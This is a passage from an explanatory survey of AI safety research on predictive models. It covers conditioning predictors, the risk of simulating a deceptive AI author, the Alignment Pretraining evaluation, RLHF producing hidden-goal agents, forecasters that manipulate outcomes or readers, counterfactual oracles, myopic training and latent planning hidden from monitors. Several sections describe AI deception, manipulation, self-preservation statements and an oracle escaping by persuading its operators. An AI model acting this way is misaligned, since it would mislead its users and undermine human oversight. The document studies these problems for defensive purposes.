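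More generally, users can condition a model only on observations, such as a report of a discovery, not on the discovery itself. An observation always has several possible explanations, and the model's output may reflect one the user did not intend.

The more ambitious plan is to describe a capable research group starting a project, then ask the model for what the group published a year later. To answer well, the model would have to work out what the group discovered during that year. The advantage over training a model to imitate particular people is that the predictor could produce the work of a team that never existed. It may not do so by default, because a model that has seen only past text may treat a document from 2050 as fiction. One GPT-3.5 model often classified newspaper extracts dated after 2022 as inauthentic. Possible fixes include training on documents in date order and labelling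 each with its true date and web address.

### When the likeliest author is another AI

The main danger in the plan comes from asking for very good work. Suppose that 1 per cent of the texts that might follow a prompt are by an AI, and that a text of the requested quality is 50 times likelier to come from an AI than from a person. Out of 10,000 candidates, 9,900 are by people and 100 are by AIs. If 1 human text in 1,000 is good enough, about 10 human texts qualify. If 50 AI texts in 1,000 are good enough, 5 AI texts qualify. The chance that the model is simulating an AI is then

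(0.01 × 50) ÷ (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.34, or 34 per cent.

If the user asks for work so good that an AI author is 500 times more likely than a human author to produce it, the chance that the author is an AI rises to 83 per cent. If AIs come to write 10 per cent of the candidate texts, the chance rises to 85 per cent even at the original standard. Hubinger and colleagues expect both changes as AI improves. In their example, an exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by two people in 1990, but by a program in 2022. They also found a hint of this effect in language models. A GPT-3.5 model's essay on the future of AI ended with a statement that an AI writer had produced it, although earlier fine-tuning may have made this statement more likely.

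An AI author may not be malign. If a tenth of the AIs in the example were malign, the risk of imitating one would be a little over 3 per cent for a single request, but about 50 per cent over 20 independent requests. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about requests for something like a complete solution to alignment within a year. A person is unlikely to produce that, so the model might predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI that published a false solution to manipulate its readers.

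The model does not have to be superintelligent for this to matter. They point out that it would be unwise to take advice from a human researcher who was doing his best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. The training data does not have to contain any such AI either. It is enough that the model assigns some probability to one existing. The approach also tends to fail where people need it most. The predictions are fairly safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely in the future that the model predicts, but people in that future would be fairly safe even without the predictions.

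One remedy is for the prompt to describe a world with fewer AIs. It might include evidence of a disaster that stopped computer chip production, or even of a nuclear war that left enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. If this cut the AI share of candidate texts from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the 34 per cent chance would fall to about 5 per cent.

But strange evidence is more likely to be fake. The model may assign a small probability, q, to a malign superintelligence already existing that can fake whatever evidence the prompt contains. If p is the probability that the evidence would arise honestly, the probability that it is fake is q ÷ (q + (1 − q)p). The following figures use a q of 1 in 10,000 for illustration.

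| Chance of the evidence arising honestly | Chance that an AI faked it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

A more elaborate description can therefore make a prompt less safe. The calculation assumes that the hidden AI would certainly fake this particular evidence. If it probably wouldn't, prompts can be stranger and still be safe, but only up to a limit.

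Training only on text from before powerful AI was plausible would lower q, but it would mean discarding recent data. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model learns to predict only human authors. This fails if some AI text remains, and an AI could evade the filter by persuading people to write text on its behalf. Another option is to describe a world in which developers built their AIs by a sound method. This is useful as a fallback, but it requires some idea of what a sound method is.

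It might also help to split a large problem into smaller requests that people could plausibly have fulfilled. The requests have to run in parallel, because if a user feeds one predicted year of research into the next prompt, a year's work seems to have appeared overnight, which is unlikely without an AI. Running many requests also gives a malign author more chances to appear, as in the example of 20 requests, unless the model already assigns nearly all its probability to one kind of world.

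The simplest remedy is to ask the model for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying increasingly demanding prompts and stopping once the output no longer improves, since asking for more than the model can do adds risk without benefit. All the remedies fail for a text that no conceivable group of people could have written, because its simulated author must be an AI, however carefully the user describes the situation.

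### Competitiveness up to the best human work

Hubinger and colleagues set the limit for conditioning at what any group of highly capable people could do in perfect conditions over a reasonable period (they suggest five years). They do not claim that conditioning works beyond that limit, but they hope that the first models able to transform society will fall below it and that people can use those models to work out how to align stronger ones.

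janus is more expansive about what predictors can do, and notes that a model trained on random behaviour, the Decision Transformer, matched the best systems at learning from recorded data. The two positions are compatible. A predictor may well be able to exceed every author in its data, but under the conditioning proposal it would have to simulate an AI to do so.

Predicting humans has drawbacks even below the ceiling. Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, and the best way to divide a problem depends on what the solver is good at. A model that divides it as a person would may give itself steps it is bad at. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious problem. They also note that a model predicting a helpful human will say it is human when a user asks, which is unacceptable in an AI assistant. They suggest having it predict a human pretending to be an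 AI, or using a second model to rewrite the answers.

They argue for the proposal's implementation competitiveness by pointing out that developers already build predictors. Most of the computation goes into pre-training, and they believe that fine-tuning mainly directs abilities the model already has. If so, developers could follow the proposal by keeping their current practice and writing more careful prompts. But if ordinary fine-tuning turns the model into something other than a predictor, developers who followed the proposal would have to change or abandon that step, while their competitors would keep it.

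### Whether a predictor is easier to learn than a deceiver

The case for achievability rests on the earlier argument that prediction is such a simple goal that a deceptive agent would be little or no simpler than an honest predictor. Both programs would do well in training, and both need much the same model of the world. The predictor also needs a specification of the camera and a rule for reporting what the camera will probably show next, while the deceptive agent needs a specification of its own goal and a rule for choosing the output that serves it. Hubinger and colleagues think both rules are short, so the comparison depends on whether the camera takes more information to specify than the deceptive agent's goal.

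Hubinger and colleagues apply this comparison to two accounts of how training works. In the first, the order in which a model learns things matters, and deception arises if the model understands the training objective before it comes to pursue it. A simple objective leaves little time for this to happen. In the second, training finds roughly the simplest program that scores well, regardless of order. When the objective is simple, a deceptive program is no longer clearly simpler than a non-deceptive one. They add that deception requires a model to know about its own situation, and predicting web pages gives it little reason to learn about that, at least at first.

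The camera is the weak point because the easiest way to specify it is to let the model consider every process that might have produced its data, including simulations run by some future AI. That AI could then control the model's predictions by deciding what happens in the simulation, which Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture. Better prompts don't solve this, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. They therefore want the model to have a fixed, physical idea of where its data comes from, such as particular websites between particular years. This is the added complexity, noted earlier, that a deceptive agent might avoid. They suggest collecting data as simply as possible, which would make the honest description shorter.

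The paper itself raises two further objections. First, a predictor might solve a hard problem by searching for a useful algorithm and running it, and that algorithm could be misaligned. An aligned agent would avoid this because it cares about the result, but a predictor cares about its predictions only in the limited sense that it outputs them. Second, developers would struggle to catch deception by checking predictions, because nobody can compare an account of a world that never existed with the facts.

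The argument therefore depends on the relative length of two short descriptions, and nobody has measured either. Their lengths depend on how a network represents things, which researchers can so far only partly interpret. The argument gives some reason to prefer prediction to more complicated targets, but it is far from showing that pre-training produces honest predictors.

### Changing the AI that a model predicts

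Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking a predictor to play an AI. Companies do this when they turn a base model into a chat assistant. If the simulator account is right, descriptions of AIs in the training data should affect how the assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI.

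Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. Pre-training used 500 billion tokens of general web text, and a second stage, called midtraining, used 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which eliminated 9.3 per cent of the pre-training data, and replaced it with other text. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents that made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed AIs considering the same temptations and behaving well. These documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots.

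Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the evaluation's 4,174 questions from texts on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers one aligned action and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant, and averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, with the two answers in both orders.

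| Base model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 per cent is large, and the result on the other questions suggests that the model had learned more than particular answers. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is more mixed. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices, but extra stories of misaligned AIs raised the score by only 6 points on questions that matched the documents, and not at all on the others. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so a score of 45 or 51 may partly reflect a small model that made no firm prediction about what an AI would do, whereas training on the good examples clearly led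 it to make one.

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They fine-tuned each on 2.15 million example conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Much of the benefit of pre-training remained. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the unfiltered model.

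Some of the other results are harder to explain. After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. The model trained on good examples became slightly worse, perhaps because the safety data in post-training covered misuse and toxic language rather than deception or power-seeking.

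Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout. The post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples were added throughout. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Some individual scores fell further, including an 11-point drop on each of two reasoning tests when the examples were added throughout. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per model, so they could not say how much of this was due to chance.

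The models chose between two written options, which differs greatly from using tools to carry out a long task as an agent. They were too weak to attempt such tasks. The training also did not prevent the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Still, the experiment supports a central prediction of the simulator account. It also suggests a remedy that Hubinger and colleagues did not emphasise. They considered describing a world with aligned AIs in the prompt, but developers can instead add text about such AIs to the training data, so that the model predicts them by default.

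### Chat models after reinforcement learning

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a person who talks to a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. The paper cites evidence from models' behaviour, from how training on one thing affects behaviour on others, and from work on models' internals. Like Tice and colleagues, it recommends adding examples of AIs behaving well to the training data.

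Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the theory to explain why its assistants seem so human. According to its *Persona Selection Model*, a shorter companion piece, human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and the company would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

The character is more lasting in this account than in the original one by janus, where a character can vanish when the scene changes. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that such characters are too short-lived for some purposes, and reserves the word "persona" for a stable profile that an observer could recognise again. If post-training produces one stable Assistant, developers can study its character in advance, which they cannot do for every character a base model might produce. But a stable character with lasting goals is closer to the agents that the simulator approach was meant to avoid.

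The simulator account is harder to defend for models trained with reinforcement learning. The argument that a predictor has no incentive to steer events relied on the model generating nothing during pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. In the standard version for chat models in 2023, the reward came from a second model trained on people's judgements of which answers were better.

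Hubinger and colleagues consider two possible results of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under what they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the model is still a predictor, now conditioned on a situation in which people write highly rated answers. Alternatively, the model might be an agent that tries to get a high reward, or that has some other goal and hides it.

A mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues gives the first possibility some support. Developers often subtract a penalty when a model's answers drift away from those of the base model. Let P₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives to answer x, r(x) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that score best overall are then

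P(x) ∝ P₀(x) · exp(r(x) ÷ β).

This has the same form as updating on evidence, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the base model gives a rude answer 90 per cent of the time and a polite one 10 per cent, and the reward is 0 for the rude answer and 1 for the polite one. The polite answer rises to 23 per cent with β at 1, and to 94 per cent with β at 0.2. With no penalty, the model would always give the answer with the highest reward, however unlikely it was under the base model.

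Hubinger and colleagues think the penalty could keep the model a predictor if this result holds in practice. But the formula describes only the probabilities of answers, not the program that produces them. A deceptive agent could give the same answers during training and different ones later.

They describe two ways in which an agent might emerge. First, a model already has planning machinery from learning to predict people. Once training rewards only the assistant's answers, the model no longer has to represent the rest of the world or the assistant's place in it, so training could strip the simulation down to the planner. Second, the situation that the model is supposed to assume may be complicated to describe. The user supplies that description in an ordinary prompt, but here the model has to store it, and an agent with a simple goal might have a shorter description. Mixing pre-training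 data into the later training should help against the first problem, since the model would still have to predict text other than the assistant's answers.

Even a model that remains a predictor may be predicting the wrong situation, because predicting a very helpful AI could earn exactly the same reward as predicting an AI that is pretending to be helpful.

Shanahan and colleagues limited their account mainly to base models and said that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after reinforcement learning. They noted earlier work by Perez and colleagues in which some training from human feedback made models more likely to express a wish to preserve themselves. Shanahan and colleagues still thought it better to treat such statements as role-play than to take them literally.

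The Alignment Pretraining experiment shows that expectations from pre-training can survive light post-training on example conversations and pairs of answers. It left out the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that leading developers now use, so it does not show whether those expectations survive much heavier training on results. This matters a great deal for conditioning, because if reinforcement learning has produced an agent with its own objective, describing a safer situation in the prompt will not remove that objective.

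## Forecasters that ignore the effects of their own forecasts

A language model in pre-training cannot change the text it has to predict, but a system that forecasts future events can change those events, because people may act on a forecast before the event happens. A forecast of high inflation can lead shops to raise their prices, and a forecast of crime in one district can bring more police there. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the probability of the event it predicts. Some predictive systems already affect events in this way. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that researchers on algorithmic fairness have paid too little attention to performative prediction.

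The training goal is a forecaster that reports what it expects and gives no weight to what its report will cause. It could answer questions about the real future without having a reason to influence events. But the usual way of rewarding accuracy also rewards a forecaster for making the world easier to predict.

### Scoring a forecast that changes the outcome

A proper scoring rule is one under which an honest report gets the best expected score, provided that the report has no effect on the outcome. The penalty of −log p used to train language models is one such rule, and squared error is another. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, its squared-error loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is q, the expected loss is

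(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures how far the reported probability p is from the true probability q. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and it is largest when q is 0.5. A forecaster that can't affect q can reduce its loss only by moving p closer to q, but one that can affect q can also reduce its loss by pushing q towards 0 or 1.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast that a bank will fail with probability p, and depositors' reactions make the actual probability of failure 0.1 + 0.8p. The forecast matches the actual probability only if p is 0.5.

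| Report | Chance that the bank then fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

The honest report has the worst expected loss, so a forecaster that seeks the best score will report 0 or 1. Squared error does not favor the report that saves the bank. If the forecaster reports 1, the bank has a 90 per cent chance of failing, compared with 50 per cent after an honest report.

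In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the probability of the event once the report has been made. There can be several fixed points. In their own bank example, where depositors react in a more complicated way, reports of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all honest. The expected losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so even a forecaster that never lied would do better by avoiding the 60 per cent report, and would be indifferent between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails.

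There are also cases where no forecast would be accurate once people acted on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. Any forecast above 70 per cent triggers the care and lowers the chance to 20 per cent, while a forecast of 70 per cent or lower leaves it at 90. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, the closest the forecaster can get to 90 without triggering the care, and it leads to the most deaths because these patients go without that care.

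### How far the best-scoring report is from an honest one

These examples involve strong effects, but weak effects also distort forecasts. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only honesty gets the best score when forecasts have no effect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there are situations with a single honest report where some other report scores better. They also show that if the influence of reports on outcomes varies smoothly and in a suitably random way, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

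The size of the error depends on how much the forecaster influences the outcome. For squared error and two outcomes, their bound implies that the best-scoring report differs from the resulting probability by at most L × |p − 0.5|, where p is the report and L is the largest change in the probability per unit change in the report. Suppose the bank instead fails with probability 0.56 + 0.2p, so that L is 0.2. The honest report is 70 per cent, which matches the resulting probability of failure. The best-scoring report is about 77 per cent, but it raises the probability of failure only to about 71 per cent. If L is above 0.5 in a linear example like this one, the best-scoring report is always 0 or 1.

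Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and in half the cases it was above 0.076. These were toy cases in which reports had a linear effect, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be for forecasts of real banks or elections.

If there are two possible outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, some proper scoring rule will in principle bring the best report as close to honest as the designer likes. But the rule must then reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and the ratio grows exponentially as the designer demands smaller errors. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half.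 An AI trained with such a rule might forecast badly wherever accuracy earned little reward. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error that a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

The other remedy is to change what the forecaster optimises. It can take the current probabilities as given, choose the best report for those, and repeat, rather than choosing a report and its consequences together. In the first bank example, if the forecaster starts at 0.9, banks fail 82 per cent of the time, so it moves to 0.82, then to about 0.76, and eventually to 0.5. Ordinary retraining on past outcomes works roughly like this. The procedure settles on an honest report without selecting it for making the outcome easy to predict.

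A forecaster that ignores the effects of its forecasts may still settle on an honest report that leads to a bad outcome, because it has no reason to either cause or prevent a bank run. In the example with three honest reports, a forecaster that starts at 55 per cent drifts down to 10, while one that starts at 65 drifts up to 90. This small difference at the start determines whether the bank probably survives.

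### Forecasts conditional on an action

A forecast changes the outcome mainly because people respond to it. One way to remove this effect is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, such as the chance that a bank fails if the central bank lends it money and the chance that it fails without the loan. Each question then specifies the reader's decision, so the forecast can't change the answer by influencing that decision.

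The forecaster can still influence which action the reader takes. Suppose that project A would succeed with probability 0.6 and project B with probability 0.05, and the reader funds whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the reader chooses A, and the expected squared-error loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it falsely reports 0 for A and honestly reports 0.05 for B, the reader chooses B and misses out on a good project, but the expected loss falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The false forecast adds nothing to the loss because nobody carries out project A, so nobody can check it.

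In the hospital example, the forecaster does best by claiming that extra care would raise the chance of death above 90 per cent. The hospital then withholds the care, and outcomes are easier to predict when 90 per cent of patients die than when 20 per cent do.

A symmetric scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one forecaster, no such rule guarantees that a reader who always takes the action with the best forecast will choose the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. An asymmetric rule can avoid this problem by rewarding the forecaster when the reader gets a good outcome. But the designer must then specify how good each outcome is, which a pure forecaster was supposed to make unnecessary.

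The reader could also choose actions at random, giving each one some chance, so that the forecaster could be penalized for any false report. This works in theory, but it requires a real commitment to occasionally take terrible actions. Making the chances of those actions very small doesn't help much in training, because the forecaster then needs an enormous number of examples to learn from the rare cases.

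### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson avoids the impossibility result by using two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so the scores add up to zero. A forecaster no longer gains by getting the reader to choose a more predictable project, because that makes its rivals' forecasts more accurate too.

In the project example, suppose both forecasters falsely report 0 for A and honestly report 0.05 for B. The reader chooses B, and the two forecasters tie. If one of them changes its report for A to the true 0.6, the reader chooses A. The honest forecaster then has an expected loss of 0.24, against 0.60 for its rival, so it gains 0.36 by being honest. Similarly, if one forecaster exaggerates B's probability of success to 0.9, the reader chooses B, and a rival that honestly reports 0.05 wins by about 0.72.

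Hudson's main theorem assumes that the reader judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it and takes the action that looks best. It shows that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can improve its score by changing only its own reports. It also shows that in every equilibrium, the reader takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities. Another theorem shows that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

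The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters have different information and make mistakes, and Hudson leaves this case to future work. The reader must also stick to the decision rule even when forecasts conflict, which can mean ignoring half of them. With exactly two forecasters, a reader whose preferences meet a standard condition of rational choice can average the forecasts instead. With three or more, averaging may fail because one honest forecaster can't always outweigh several who make the best action look worse than it is.

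The guarantee is also weaker for actions that the reader doesn't take. A forecaster can be wrong about those without being penalized, unless the error is bad enough that a rival could gain by getting the reader to take the action. Adding a little randomness to the reader's choice solves this for any action that has some chance of being taken. Unlike the earlier scheme with one forecaster, this never requires the reader to risk an action they consider unacceptable.

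Readers must also describe their options in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence what the diner orders. This detail makes the list of options very long, but the reader can split the list in half, keep the better half and repeat, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated reader usually chose the action whose forecast was best for the reader. The training deliberately rewarded forecasters for influencing this choice. Without a remedy, the forecaster became more accurate about whichever action the reader took, but its accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply. The reader's results stopped improving at about the same point. With competitive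 scoring, accuracy across all actions and the reader's results both kept rising.

In another experiment, Hudson started with a forecaster that had already learned to manipulate, and compared competitive scoring with no longer rewarding the forecaster for influencing the choice. The two methods performed almost identically when the forecaster competed against an exact copy of itself. When it competed against a slightly different version of itself, the manipulation declined faster and further.

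This suggests that developers who control the whole training process may get much of the benefit just by never rewarding influence. Competitive scoring adds more when they can't be sure of that, for instance if a model has learned to search for reports that will score well. The scheme then gives the model an incentive to report honestly, provided that its only goal is a high score. The theorem doesn't cover forecasters that have other goals and would give up accuracy to pursue them.

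### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A more direct solution is to score a forecast only when it can't have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system trained this way a counterfactual oracle. An oracle, in this sense, is an AI that can only answer questions. After it answers, a random process occasionally triggers an erasure, which means that nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer and gives the reward. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is therefore

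R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it forecasts, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by reporting what it would expect to happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2019 paper that maps out the incentives in such designs, explains that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, because the state of the actual world no longer affects its reward.

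Suppose the first bank would fail with probability 0.3 if nobody published a forecast. The oracle reports 0.3. Once depositors read the report, the probability of failure rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. The report is then 0.04 too low, but the oracle had no incentive to cause a panic.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this difference with 26 fictional companies. If the oracle's forecast stayed hidden, each company made a fixed profit. If the forecast became public, the company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A small neural network learned to forecast the hidden cases almost perfectly but kept making errors in the public ones, as it should have.

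How much the error matters depends on the question. Someone who asks about future dangers wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, so that people can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a counterfactual oracle gives this answer, and proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. A counterfactual oracle is much less useful to someone who wants to know how a plan will go once everyone has read the forecast.

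The design also puts limits on training. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if 1 answer in 100 is erased, 99 per cent of its answers teach it nothing. The automatic system must be able to check the answer, and the oracle must be unable to manipulate that system. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. And after an erasure, the operators mustn't put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle expected them to, it would forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, and self-fulfilling forecasts could return. (Scientist AI also has to deal with such forecasts.)

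Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses its answer from a short list that its operators believe is safe, such as "yes" and "no". People do read these answers, so a forecast can still be self-fulfilling, but a one-word answer is unlikely to manipulate anyone into releasing the oracle. The oracle must maximize only its reward for the current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

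### Whether myopic training produces myopic forecasters

Several of these remedies rely on a myopic objective, which scores each output alone and gives no credit for its later effects. But a forecaster's safety depends on myopic cognition, meaning that the trained model gives no weight to later effects when it computes an output. Developers can't be sure that training on a myopic objective will produce myopic cognition.

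*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learner could improve its performance by influencing future data, but its training method would not lead it to learn to do so. The paper looks for changes to the training method that would reveal the incentive without changing how the learner is scored.

In one test, a model repeatedly forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best forecast is zero for both. But if it forecasts above 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero next time and easy to forecast. A model that exploits this effect accepts a worse score now for a better one later. Models trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, almost never exploited the effect.

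The result changed when the researchers added population-based training. This method trains many models at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each model still learned from its immediate loss alone. But a model that had been making its own future easier did better when the method compared models, so the method tended to copy it. With large populations, the models often learned to sacrifice present accuracy for future accuracy.

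Another test was a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. An agent that maximizes only the current round's reward should always defect. A simple learning method again passed the test by defecting, but adding population-based training often led to cooperation.

Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, sometimes failed even without a population. The researchers set it to ignore all future rewards, yet in three of five runs the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its data mostly came from cooperation after cooperation, which gave a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which lost half a point. Its estimated reward for cooperation could therefore be about as high as for defection,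 although defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round. The agent behaved as if it cared about later rounds, without planning for them, because its estimates treated a correlation between action and reward as the action's effect.

The researchers also simulated a news service that learns to predict what its users will click. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests more and shifted the user base faster. The extra shift appeared only in models that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weaker models may predict too poorly to find the incentive.

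Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the models through separate copies of the environment so that each one leaves before it can benefit from its own influence. Context swapping reduced the problem to near-normal levels in most versions of the two simple tests, but it did not work well for the news service.

The experiments are small, but they show that a myopic score is not enough. Developers also have to consider everything else that selects among models. A company that runs several forecasters and keeps the one with the best record over a year is selecting in a similar way, even if it trains each one only on past data. Hudson notes that the problem could also arise if a model searches for the report with the best expected score, or if it learns from historical data and generalises badly once its forecasts begin to affect events. Myopic reinforcement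 learning, as in the later proposal MONA, raises the same question for agents.

### Planning a text and steering the world

Language models provide evidence on a narrower version of the question. A model stores the results of its computations at each token and can reuse them at later ones. Although the penalty for each prediction depends only on the next token, training also adjusts earlier computations to reduce later penalties, so the usual objective already rewards some preparation for later predictions in the same text.

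Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared two possible explanations for the information about later tokens that researchers had found inside models. One is pre-caching, in which a model computes things it doesn't need yet because they will be useful later. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the computations that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones. To tell these apart, they trained models so that penalties on later tokens couldn't adjust earlier computations. Such a model can still leave breadcrumbs, but training doesn't reward it for pre-caching.

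On an artificial task that was very hard to do without preparation, ordinary training worked almost perfectly and myopic training did little better than always answering zero. The difference was small on natural text, where a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had an average penalty of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. The myopic model therefore gave the correct token a probability about 11 per cent lower on average. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens had a penalty of 5.33, so breadcrumbs accounted for most of the benefit of context. Pre-caching became more important as models got larger, up to the largest that Wu and colleagues tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models trained on next-token prediction prepared further ahead when the task demanded it.

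In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count such preparation as planning only if the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write both that word and a suitable lead-up. They credit the first causal evidence of planning to Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It represented "rabbit" in advance, and when the researchers altered that representation, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

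Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Switching off the internal features that represented "accountant" and similar words made the models get "an" wrong more often. Amplifying those features where a model had failed greatly improved its performance. In rhyming couplets, however, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom prepared the rest of the line for it.

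Other studies of rhyme also found that planning varies between models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from internal activity at the line break in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They then tested whether replacing that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme would make the model switch rhymes, and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information. *What's the plan?* (2026) compared a feature for words that rhyme with "night" in two older models. In Gemma2 9B, the feature was also active at the line break, where a plan for the next line would be useful, but in Llama 3.1 8B it was not.

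These results are evidence against the idea that a model trained on next-token prediction prepares only for the next token, but they don't show that such a model chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. A model that chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming is preparing for a later word in the same text. During pre-training that word is already fixed, so preparing for it can improve the model's prediction but can't change the word. A forecaster that causes a bank run changes the event it is forecasting. It would have to represent its readers, predict how they will respond to each possible report, and choose its report on that basis.

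The two abilities may still be related, because a model that can work backwards from a planned word has some of the mechanisms it would need to work backwards from a planned reaction. It can also plan the word without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen mention this as a safety concern, because people who monitor only a model's written reasoning would not see the plan.

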